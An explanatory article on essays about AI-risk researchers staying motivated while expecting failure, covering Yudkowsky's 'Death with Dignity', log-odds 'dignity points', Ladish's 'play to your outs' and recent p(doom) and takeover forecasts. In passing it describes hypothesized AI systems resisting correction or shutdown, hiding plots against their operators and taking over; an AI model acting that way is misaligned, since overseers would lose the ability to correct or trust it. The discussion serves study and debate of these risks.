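# Working on AI risk while expecting failure: dignity, acceptance and "playing to your outs"

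## What problem do these essays try to solve?

Since 2022, people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published a series of essays on how to keep working and stay well while expecting to fail. The best known is "Death with Dignity" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who thinks that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. He proposed that his readers aim to raise the chance of survival rather than aim for survival itself, and measure each contribution in "dignity points". Jeffrey Ladish, another writer on AI risk, replied that they should "play to their outs", like a losing card player who looks for a card that could still win the game (an out) and plays as if it will come. Other essays draw on psychotherapy, philosophy and the experience of terminal illness.

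Most of the essays appeared on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, whose members try to correct errors in their own reasoning and like to put probabilities on their beliefs. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the safety of superhuman AI long before any company was close to building it.

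The argument for expecting catastrophe is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its builders intend. A system with different goals would have a reason to resist correction, since being switched off or rewritten would stop it from achieving those goals. If it were also far more capable than its overseers, they would fail to correct it, and humanity would get no second attempt. Competition between companies and between countries discourages any of them from slowing down to check. Sceptics reject one or more of these steps. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, denies that a superintelligent machine would have any built-in drive to preserve itself.

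People who debate the argument often state their conclusion as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as rationalist shorthand and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Yudkowsky puts his p(doom) above 95%, while LeCun puts his below 0.01%. Such estimates are hard to compare because people define doom differently, consider different time periods, and make different assumptions about the AI that companies build. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents that figure as his estimate of human extinction.

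### How far the estimates differ

Several well-placed people became much more alarmed in November 2026. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation that September, gave three public lectures in Toronto. The journalist Paul Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems with goals of their own would run the world as humans do now and nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover. He put the chance of one in those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he had already written in September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on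 track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

A few days after the lectures, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course.

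In the same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. By then, a company would rather keep its automated researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Three months earlier, the group member who expected this soonest gave only even odds of it happening before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts are about timing, not whether the outcome will be catastrophic, but the group adds that companies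 are not on track to align such a researcher, that is, to make it pursue the goals they intend.

Broader panels have given lower risks and later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is in most respects easier than beating top experts at virtually everything, yet the panel's dates are about two decades later than the AI Futures Project's date for that harder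 standard.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Speed therefore explains only part of the disagreement with Christiano, since even in the rapid case the experts gave just a 1% chance by 2030. The forecasts also concern different events, as AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity. Both polls closed by mid-June 2026, months before METR's estimate, and the panel may answer differently now.

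AI researchers disagree about AI risk more than any median suggests. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models, whose answers clustered around 10%, probably in part because the models echo published polls. A newer survey, which Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of respondents want to slow or stop frontier development.

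Groups that gather because of the subject give higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people at a Harvard discussion, surveyed before it began. In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit for leaders in the field of existential risk polled those attending, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%, and nine said 70% or more. Near-certainty of doom is therefore a minority view even among people who work on the problem. The essays are written mainly for that minority, and for readers who fear it may be right.

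### Why long odds sap motivation

Suppose humanity has a 2% chance of survival, and one researcher's whole career would raise it to 2.001%. Multiplying that increase by the eight billion people alive today gives an expected 80,000 lives saved, not counting anyone not yet born. Few people in any profession do as much good. Yet the researcher should also expect, with about 98% confidence, that everyone will die anyway, and her work has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the outcome.

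The researcher's difficulty comes partly from the low odds of success, not only from how little she can change them. A colleague who puts the chance of survival at 90%, and who also adds one in 100,000 to it, makes no larger a difference. But the colleague, like most people in large enterprises, can expect to have been part of an effort that worked, and can take heart from that. The researcher, who puts the chance at 2%, can expect neither to see an effect from her own work nor to share in a success.

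*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short LessWrong summary of Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that people who believe nothing they can do has a decent chance of working will often do nothing, rather than whatever has the best chance. They may lie in bed, too depressed to work, or take a large salary at a technology company and spend it on short-term pleasures. The summary lists three ways out. A person could change her psychology so that long odds no longer discourage her, which would be ideal, but the track record suggests that this is very hard. She could persuade herself that the odds are better than they are, but the error would distort her other beliefs and, through them, her plans. Or she could keep her beliefs and change her goal, as Yudkowsky recommends.

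The summary cites no research for its claim about psychology, and low odds do not stop everyone. People buy lottery tickets, and candidates stand in elections they are sure to lose. Still, the problem is real for people who are discouraged by low odds, because calculating that the work is worth continuing does not help them continue.

### Four questions and three kinds of acceptance

Advice on this problem often mixes questions that have separate answers. Ruby, a LessWrong author, lists four in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*: what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel.

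What to believe, including p(doom) and how firmly to hold that estimate, is a matter of evidence. What to do depends on how much difference each available action would make, and you can't work that out from p(doom) alone. If p(doom) is 98%, one project might still improve the chances while another has no effect. Attention is a matter of how much time a person spends on the risk. Someone with a grim estimate might think about it once a month, while someone else reads every alarming post and learns nothing that changes their estimate or their plan. Feelings can differ even between colleagues who agree on the number, with one in steady grief and the other in fairly good spirits.

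People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. One person says "We are doomed, so there is no point" and decides without asking whether the work would change anything. Another says "I feel hopeless, so the odds must be terrible" and treats a mood as evidence, which is risky if depression makes all predictions gloomier, as Ruby suspects. A third says "If you really believed this, you would be in pieces" and assumes that only one feeling fits the belief.

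The word "acceptance" causes similar trouble, because it can mean accepting an estimate, a feeling or an outcome. Suppose a lawyer thinks her client's appeal has a 5% chance. She accepts the estimate when she treats 5% as her honest view and stops looking for reasons to call it 40%. She accepts her feelings when she lets herself feel dread, without fighting it or waiting for it to pass before she opens the file. She accepts the outcome when she stops trying to change it, which here would mean not filing the appeal.

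A lawyer can do the first two and still file a very good appeal. It might even be better, since she knows which arguments are weak and doesn't waste effort pretending otherwise. But a person may also give up on the outcome because she cannot bear the feelings that come with trying. So advice to "accept doom" is unclear unless the adviser says which of the three they mean. Ruby's guide recommends making room for the emotions but firmly rejects accepting the reality that causes them.

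### Odds and log odds

Yudkowsky states his goal in terms of log odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance of survival gives odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With base 2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each additional bit doubles the odds.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −2 |
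| 33% | 1 to 2 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 67% | 2 to 1 | +1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | +2 |

Each row doubles the odds of the row above, so each step is worth one bit. The steps in probability are unequal, and they become very small near the ends of the scale. Doubling odds of 1 to 1,000 raises the chance of survival from about 0.1% to about 0.2%, while doubling even odds raises it from 50% to 67%.

This scale appeals to someone who expects to lose because doubling a very poor chance registers as a full step instead of a negligible change. But the scale changes only how a gain looks. In expected lives, the improvement from 50% to 67% is still worth well over a hundred times as much as the one from 0.1% to 0.2%. One person's contribution also remains small in log odds. A career that raises humanity's chance from 2% to 2.001% adds about 0.0007 of a bit.

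## What did "Death with Dignity" propose?

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He argued that humanity would not solve AI alignment, and would not even try very hard. Since he thought survival was practically unattainable, he proposed that people who care about it aim instead to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". He measures dignity as an increase in humanity's log odds of survival.

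### A goal within reach

Yudkowsky begins with his reasons for despair. MIRI had not solved the problem and knew it. He gave Christiano's proposals no chance of working before DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built something lethal. He thought Chris Olah's research into what goes on inside neural networks might at best let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would then ask what to do, and nobody would know, because noticing that a system may want to kill you doesn't tell you how to build one that doesn't. They would continue the project because the warning was uncertain and rivals were close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Yudkowsky expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

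In that position, he writes, doubling the chance of survival takes it only "from 0% to 0%". His remedy for the loss of motivation is largely emotional. He advises readers to put some of their feelings into something they can get, rather than all of them into a reward they probably won't. A researcher who agrees with him can expect that her work, if it is any good, will make humanity fail a little less badly.

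Yudkowsky's examples all compare the world with one in which somebody didn't try. Without Olah, probably nobody would even attempt to read a dangerous AI's intentions from its internal workings. Yudkowsky thinks it is better for managers to hear a serious warning and go ahead anyway than for nobody to have looked. He also values MIRI's attempt. Its researchers failed, but when they started they couldn't have known the problem would be too hard for them, and a serious attempt might have been enough. He would find it much sadder to reach the end without anyone having made one.

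He also counts dignity points separately for individuals. He writes that anyone who earns humanity one point personally dies with a hundred. He doesn't derive that number from anything, but it seems meant to let people be proud of their own conduct while humanity does badly.

### Where the phrase came from

Yudkowsky had been talking this way for months. In early September 2021 he answered questions from invited, anonymous participants in an online chat. MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. One participant asked what he would have researchers work on if he could dictate it. He answered that he didn't know, and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a "miracle", meaning a development that broke his model of the situation in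 humanity's favour, and could prepare for it by trying to die with more dignity "on the mainline", the course of events he thought most likely.

When another participant asked what that would involve, he offered some tentative suggestions. National security officials might convince their foreign counterparts that stealing the code of an AGI and running it was as bad as a full nuclear launch. More AI companies might keep their research secret, and if several of them had an AGI, they might coordinate instead of racing. He wasn't sure anyone could do these things, and he thought none of them would save humanity without technical progress on alignment.

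In other conversations from the same series, he used dignity to rank failures. With Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and funder of work on AI risk, he discussed an AI that openly plots against its operators and then learns to hide it. In his ranking, the operators die without dignity if they see the plotting stop and congratulate themselves on their latest round of training, and with even less if they had tried no such training and simply assume the AI has become smart enough to be nice. He ranked operators much higher if they could read the AI's thoughts and might catch it learning to disguise them, though he thought they could still misread what they saw.

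### How dignity points add up

The April post added a unit of measurement, the bit. A project that doubles humanity's chance of survival from "0%" to "0%" earns one bit of dignity. Strictly, one bit doubles the odds rather than the probability, but the two are almost the same for very small chances. The zeros stand for chances so small that they round to 0%, since a chance of exactly zero would still be zero when doubled and has no finite log odds.

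If p is the chance of survival, the log odds in bits are L = log₂(p / (1 − p)). Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−L)). Plotting p against L gives an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at p = 50%. Yudkowsky calls it the logistic success curve and places humanity in its "basement".

Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and ten projects then double the odds one after another.

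| Projects completed | Odds of survival | Chance of survival | Gain from the latest project, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 8 to 999 | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| 7 | 128 to 999 | 11.4% | 5.3 |
| 9 | 512 to 999 | 33.9% | 13.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% | 16.7 |

Ten projects that each earn one bit would together take humanity from near-certain death to about even odds of survival. The tenth would raise the chance of survival 167 times as much as the first.

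But the order of the projects is arbitrary. Removing any one of the ten, including the first, lowers the chance from 51% to 34%. How much probability a project adds depends on what everyone else achieves, which the people working on it can't know. The number of bits doesn't depend on this, provided that each project doubles the odds whether or not the others succeed. The bits then add up across projects, because multiplying odds adds their logarithms.

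Real projects may not satisfy that condition. Two teams that issue the same warning probably don't double the odds twice. A warning and a way to act on it may be worth far more together than the sum of their separate values. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss such cases, but he expects the total to go down as well as up. He grants that enough bits would mean humanity survives, but he predicts that a handful of projects will contribute a few, that bad news will make the situation look worse still, and that everyone will then die.

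He writes that he fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and that he burned himself out to some degree doing so. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. The shape of the curve also explains this change. Its slope is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 250 times as large at 50% as at 0.1%. If an hour of his work produced the same small gain in log odds in both periods, it added about 250 times as much probability of survival in the earlier one. Both hours would count the same in dignity, so the dignity scale can't explain why he worked harder earlier.

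### What dignity rules out

To many people, "death with dignity" suggests a patient who has stopped fighting death. Yudkowsky expected this reading, and the first imaginary questioner in his post asks whether dying with dignity means accepting that one will die and giving up a hopeless battle. He calls the idea ridiculous, since giving up would not increase the log odds of survival. He accepts that survival is unlikely, but he doesn't resign himself to dying or pretend not to regret the loss of his planet. He allows for rest, because nobody can fight at full strength all the time, but says that fighting a bit longer always earns a bit more dignity.

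The next questioner has a clever plan that will almost certainly fail. He wants to act as if it will work, because if it can't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky replies that this man has stopped planning for the real world and started planning for one that is easier to save. He will do it again, because he can respond to each new piece of bad news with another convenient assumption. If he makes three such assumptions, each with an independent 10% chance of being true, the world he is planning for has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the real one. He would also struggle to notice a real opportunity if one came up elsewhere. Yudkowsky adds that such plans usually do active harm.

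For a related reason, Yudkowsky rejects a questioner's suggestion to keep people calm by telling them that things are fine, or to exaggerate the hope to attract resources. If good people lied, he argues, nobody could learn anything from what they said, and they could no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. If a real chance of survival then appeared, they would have to undo their deceptions in a hurry and ask the people they had deceived to trust them. He adds that someone might be tempted to break a moral rule if it would really save the world, but he sees no reason to break one when the world will end regardless. For the same reasons he prefers to speak plainly about doom, even if some listeners panic, although he asks people who need to break down to do it in private or with a trusted friend.

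Yudkowsky sketches how to reach these answers by calculating expected consequences, but he doesn't trust everyone to do the calculations. When asked whether to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, some people immediately think about insurance costs, the chance of getting caught and what happens to a society without trust. Others consider only the benefit to the poor, and treat everything else as an objection to thinking about consequences. He advises this second group to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour. Asking what would be dignified is meant to give the same answers faster, including to people who would get the calculation wrong.

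The post uses "dignity" to mean both a quantity and a moral feeling, and the two don't always coincide. Yudkowsky counts it as more dignified if people make a heroic effort to produce a warning and fail because the latest AI stores its data in a slightly different format. Measured in log odds, that effort adds dignity only if it had some chance of working beforehand, however brave the people were.

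### How a dignified failure could still end in survival

Yudkowsky says the "real subtext" of the proposal is a way humanity might still survive. His model of the situation could be fundamentally wrong in a way that makes things easier than he expects. Whether people could take advantage of this would depend on what they had already prepared, and the same preparations would make for a dignified failure.

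Suppose there is a 1% chance of a lucky break, and a 10% chance that people are ready to exploit it. The chance of survival is then 0.1%. Raising readiness to 20% doubles the chance of survival to 0.2%, which earns one bit of dignity without anyone making the lucky break more likely or guessing what it would be. Perfect readiness would raise the chance only to 1%, a gain of about 3.3 bits over the original 0.1%. Any further gain would require making a lucky break more likely.

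The 2021 chat contains an example of such preparation. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says that he would like to see a team of trustworthy people who could run sizeable machine-learning projects without publishing the results. He had only "a few stupid ideas" for it to try at the time. But he thought that any world lucky enough to get a miracle would plausibly need such a team to take advantage of it, so he wanted it to exist already. A commenter on the April post gave a political example. Electing a president who understands the arguments wouldn't solve alignment, but it would make it more likely that a letter from a future Einstein got the right response. (In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that warned President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs.)

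Yudkowsky warns readers not to count on any of this, because surprises make hard problems harder more often than they make them easier. When engineers misunderstand something fundamental about rocketry, he notes, the rocket usually explodes even earlier than they feared, rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel. He also doubts that fear makes people more careful or reasonable, so he doesn't expect a sharp shock to rescue anyone. He advises readers to make the preparations and keep their emotions invested in dignity.

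### Do log odds add anything?

When someone chooses between two projects with known effects, the project that adds more bits to the present chance of survival also adds more probability. They would therefore make the same choice by following the rule "raise the probability of survival as much as you can."

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, broke Yudkowsky's argument into seven claims in a comment on Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He agreed that people reason badly when they face doom, and that those who fully accept a high chance of failure find it hard to stay motivated. But he was confused by the claim that thinking about log odds would help them, and couldn't tell how important log odds were meant to be to the argument. He also disliked the slogan. A commenter on Yudkowsky's own post asked whether anyone had made an argument about the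 chance of success that was rigorous enough for the mathematics to be useful.

Christiano gave the best answer. He disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its words, but he liked the measure because it helps people with very different estimates talk to each other. Suppose Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99% and Christiano puts it at 20%, and researchers then solve a problem both men consider extremely important. Yudkowsky might lower his estimate to 98% and Christiano might lower his to 10%. In percentage points, Christiano's gain is ten times Yudkowsky's, but in log odds the gains are about 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits, so they nearly agree about how much the result helped. They disagree about how bad things were to begin with. Another commenter compared the two men to plane crash survivors swimming west towards a coast they can't see. One thinks it is a few miles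 off and the other thinks it is a thousand, but they can agree on how far they have swum.

Christiano also described conditions under which this agreement would be exact. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold, and uncertainty about the final quality follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. The log odds of success are then proportional to the average expected quality minus the threshold, so each unit of improvement in the average adds the same number of bits, wherever the threshold is. With a normal distribution, the same improvement would instead add more bits for a pessimist who thinks the threshold is far above the average than for someone who thinks it is only just above. Nobody knows which distribution is closer to the truth.

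Someone who tries to maximise the average log odds of survival can choose badly between gambles. A commenter compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss that leads to either a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The coin toss is better for humanity because it gives a 0.55% chance overall, but its average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the guaranteed option, so this person would turn it down. She might even avoid learning more. If her estimate is 0.55%, and an investigation would move it to either 0.1% or 1% with equal probability, she expects to lose about 0.8 of a bit by investigating, even though the investigation harms nobody.

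A reply in the same thread defended log odds as a short-term score. It argued that a gambler who expects many more bets should stake only a fraction of his money on a 51% chance of doubling it, because staking everything would leave him a 49% chance of being unable to bet again. By analogy, people far down the success curve who expect more chances to improve the odds should pursue gains that build on one another instead of gambling everything on one big jump. In the long run, they should still care about the plain probability of survival. The commenter who had raised the problem wasn't fully persuaded, arguing that anyone who expects a long series of gains should already have a higher estimate of survival today.

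A blogger had already run into this difficulty in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), while looking for a way to rescale the probability of extinction so that each step down the scale would deserve the same resources. The blogger considered log odds but admitted to having no good case for minimising them. The table above shows why such a case is hard to make for anyone who cares about lives saved, since on that view the tenth bit deserves far more resources than the first.

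A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* defended dignity without relying on the arithmetic. When every plan seems to have a 0% chance of saving the world, you can't choose between them by comparing their chances. But you may still sense that one plan is worth three units of dignity and another four, and choose the second. The commenter compared this to tidying a program when you don't know where its bugs are. You can't say which bug the tidying will expose, but you have good reason to think it helps.

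The commenter acknowledges that the argument depends entirely on whether people detect dignity more reliably than small differences in the chance of survival, and gives no evidence that they do. This is plausible for some features of a plan. People can often tell whether a team is checking its assumptions or fooling itself, even if they have no idea how much the checking raises the chance of survival. But a sense of dignity can also mislead people. The commenter warns that dignity has to mean acting sanely and caring about the result. If it comes to mean avoiding a fuss or not looking strange, it will steer people away from useful work.

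### How much of it was a joke?

The date confused many readers, and Yudkowsky played on it. The last questioner in the post asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, an exchange he introduces as an easy line of retreat for people who might otherwise panic. He replies "Why, of course!", then calls the post a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. When the questioner is relieved, he tells her that only she can decide which mental world to live in, and that she should decide by working out what is true.

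The post appeared on April Fools' Day, and some readers were unsure how serious it was. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a winter solstice gathering, the speaker quotes the definition of dignity points, then mentions the date and admits to not knowing how seriously to take it. One commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought Yudkowsky had meant to provoke people rather than make a firm proposal. Ladish replied that he had heard Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days of the year, and linked to a collection of remarks about dignity from six of the MIRI conversations, published between November 2021 and March 2022.

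Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wrote in a comment that only the title and the answer to the last question were jokes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, saw and endorsed the comment before he posted it. Bensinger explained that the title was funny because neither a high p(doom) nor a way of thinking about it is a strategy. He said the rest of the post honestly described Yudkowsky's views and an attitude that Yudkowsky found motivating and was sincerely suggesting to others who shared his pessimism. Bensinger denied that the post was a preview of something Yudkowsky might have to say later. One reader replied that the confusion was understandable because the post included jokes about which parts were jokes.

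The joking title also made Yudkowsky's own outlook sound like MIRI's policy. Bensinger confirmed that the largest share of MIRI's research leadership thought humanity's chances were very low. But MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it didn't require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's estimate or to think in terms of dignity. Only five of them had replied when Bensinger surveyed them about a year earlier, and they put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

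## Is "playing to your outs" a better framing?

Ladish's reply, also from April 2022, takes its central idea from Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which two players try to reduce each other's "life" to zero. Players build their own decks, so they know which cards they might draw but not when.

### The Lightning Helix game

One of the most famous games in Magic shows the idea. At a professional tournament in Honolulu in March 2006, Craig Jones was losing the deciding game of his semifinal against Olivier Ruel. As Snyder describes in *Char To The Face*, Ruel had seven life and Jones had three, which Ruel's creatures could take with one more attack. Jones held Char, a spell that deals four damage to a creature or a player. One commentator, Mike Flores, thought he should use it on Ruel's best creature. Jones aimed it at Ruel instead, which left Ruel on three life with his creatures unharmed.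 Jones would now lose on the next attack unless his next card won the game. He drew Lightning Helix, which deals exactly three damage, and reached the final.

Jones told Snyder that his choice had seemed obvious, because killing the creature would only have delayed Ruel's victory by a turn. He also knew what he was hoping for. In *The $16,000 Lightning Helix*, his account of the tournament, he writes that a deck like his always includes the full set of Char and Lightning Helix.

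Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game, uses this match in a 2015 advice column to teach players about outs. The column also gives an invented example in which only one card can save a player, End Hostilities, which destroys every creature on the table. She can play normally, or she can play as if she will draw the card next turn, by keeping a creature safe in her hand and giving up another to protect her life total. If the card doesn't come, she loses either way. If it does, she will probably win if she has prepared, but probably still lose if she has played normally. Preparing therefore doesn't hurt her chances, whether her deck holds four copies of the card or one.

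The argument assumes that the player has no other way to win and doesn't care how she loses. Both assumptions are reasonable in a card game, but the main objections to Ladish's proposal are that they may be false elsewhere.

### What Ladish changes

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish grants for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He calls his strategy identical to Yudkowsky's but wants to change what people picture when they think about it. "Dying with dignity" makes him, like many people, think of a patient who has stopped fighting. A Magic: The Gathering player who is playing to her outs knows she will probably lose, but she stays alert and tries to win until the game is over. Ladish credits the comparison to Eli Rose.

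He also wants to keep hope, and thinks Yudkowsky's advice to invest one's feelings in dignity instead is wrong for most people. He enjoys imagining how good the far future could be if humanity survives, and says focusing his emotions on that goal helps him get up in the morning. He doesn't think this requires believing that survival is likely.

AI researchers have no list of their outs, so Ladish expects that playing to them may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. He mentions searching for alignment methods that might work, finding exceptionally talented researchers, and looking for policies that would allow more time or make the race between developers less intense. He also expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail.

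Some arithmetic shows why this could make sense. If a plan needs five independent things to go right, each with a 30% chance, it has a 0.24% chance of success. Someone who raises one of the five to 60% doubles that chance, which is worth about one bit of dignity on Yudkowsky's scale. She doesn't have to pretend that the other four are more likely than they are.

In a comment under the essay, Ladish said he was very confident that the dignity framing was counterproductive for him, and somewhat confident that "playing to your outs" was a useful one for him and people like him. He was not very confident that everyone should switch, because he didn't know how many people would react as he did.

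### Does aiming for dignity weaken the effort?

Other readers had similar objections to the dignity framing. The best known came from AI_WAIFU, a pseudonymous commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who rejected the framing with an obscenity. AI_WAIFU argued that, whatever the best course of action might be, making it one's goal to help humanity die with dignity is emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future, and didn't want to survive and look back on having settled for dignity. AI_WAIFU also thought the post was likely to push readers into unproductive gloom.

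Another commenter answered with a story about a man who decides early in life to build a time machine. He grows more and more pessimistic, but the prize seems too great to give up, so he keeps making plans that could work only if time travel were possible. If he lowered his ambitions, he could plan for the real world and might invent a flying car. The story shows how an inspiring goal can distort someone's plans, but it isn't a close match for Yudkowsky's proposal. A flying car is useful even if nobody ever travels in time, whereas someone who switches to dignity points is still measuring progress towards the original goal.

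Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, worried that people would search for plans less well if they aimed for dignity. He imagined someone whose mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault. As Turner understood Yudkowsky's advice, this person shouldn't get his hopes up about opening the vault and should look for dignified plans, which might work if somebody had installed the door incorrectly. In that position, Turner would look for plans to get his mother out, while remembering that he would probably fail. He thought this search was also more likely to find the dignified plans.

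Turner supported this with a passage from one of Yudkowsky's own older essays, which warns against merely wanting to have tried. A person who wants a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket with his last dollar and tell himself that he did his best with what he had. If he aims to maximise his chances with what he has, he can easily convince himself that his first idea does so. Only someone who badly wants the result will keep looking for a better plan.

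An American football team that is 30 points behind with eight minutes left needs four touchdowns, and can probably get them in time only by throwing long passes, most of which will fail. Short passes would bring steady progress, perhaps two touchdowns, and a more respectable defeat, which a coach who worries about his reputation may prefer. Under Yudkowsky's definition, that defeat earns no extra dignity, because the short passes don't make winning more likely. But someone who remembers the word "dignity" and forgets the definition could easily aim for a respectable defeat.

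Turner's objection is strong because nobody can measure humanity's log odds, so people can award themselves dignity points with little risk of being contradicted. But aiming to win doesn't fully solve this problem. Unlike the man outside the vault, who can see that the door is still shut, an alignment researcher may get no clear sign that her first plan has failed until it is too late to try another, so she too could persuade herself that it was good enough.

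Bensinger liked both AI_WAIFU's comment and the Yudkowsky post it attacked. He thought Yudkowsky was trying to stop people from losing sight of reality, while AI_WAIFU was trying to stop them from losing motivation. He advised people to try several framings and keep whichever worked for them, since minds differ and each person knows their own best.

When Ladish's essay appeared, Bensinger suggested that people might need the two framings at different times. He wrote that if Yudkowsky had announced a "Play To Your Outs" strategy, it wouldn't have helped readers face the grim facts, and so wouldn't have made them less tempted to deceive themselves or break ethical rules. But he expected that many readers who had absorbed those warnings would do better work if they thought about outs from day to day. Around October 2017, he had gone through something like a period of mourning himself. He thought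 it had been important, but he didn't want to feel that way hour by hour while working.

One commenter under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* preferred the dignity framing. The commenter, who admitted to knowing almost nothing about psychology, argued that if survival depends on a miracle in the last months before superhuman AI, the people in a position to use it will need to stay calm, and they may manage this better if they have already faced the likelihood of death. Bensinger's suggestion partly accommodates this argument.

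The evidence on motivation is just as thin on the other side. Ladish said a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation. But one reader of Yudkowsky's post decided to work on alignment after realising that the experts had no solution. These anecdotes fit Bensinger's view that people differ, but they can't show which reaction is more common.

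### Nobody knows all the outs

Joe Collman, another commenter on Ladish's essay, thought that the comparison with Magic failed at its most important point, because people facing AI risk don't know their outs as a Magic player does. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs that a person has thought of may be a small fraction of those that exist. If she plays to the ones she knows, she may ruin others while still feeling that she is playing to her outs. This can happen without her ever deciding that nobody will find another approach, if she simply doesn't consider the question. Collman suggested that anyone who adopts the framing should first imagine someone screaming at them, over and over, that they will never know all their outs.

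A second commenter added that one out might be that the next few turns are less devastating than the player expects. In that case, ordinary sensible play would be better than almost any play aimed at a particular out.

Suppose a player can hold her position or go all in. If her position is as bad as it looks, holding wins 1% of the time and going all in wins 10%, so she should go all in. But suppose there is a 15% chance that her position is better than it looks, and that holding would then win 80% of the time. Going all in would still win only 10%, because it throws away whatever was good about the position.

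| Move | Wins if things are as bad as they look (85% likely) | Wins if things are better (15% likely) | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1% | 80% | 12.9% |
| Go all in | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Holding is now the better move, although it is probably wrong for the position she is in. More than 90% of its wins come from the case in which she has misjudged the game. The two moves are equally good if the chance of a better position is about 11.4%, so her decision depends on whether she is 85% or 90% sure of her assessment. Few people can judge their confidence that precisely about something as new as superhuman AI.

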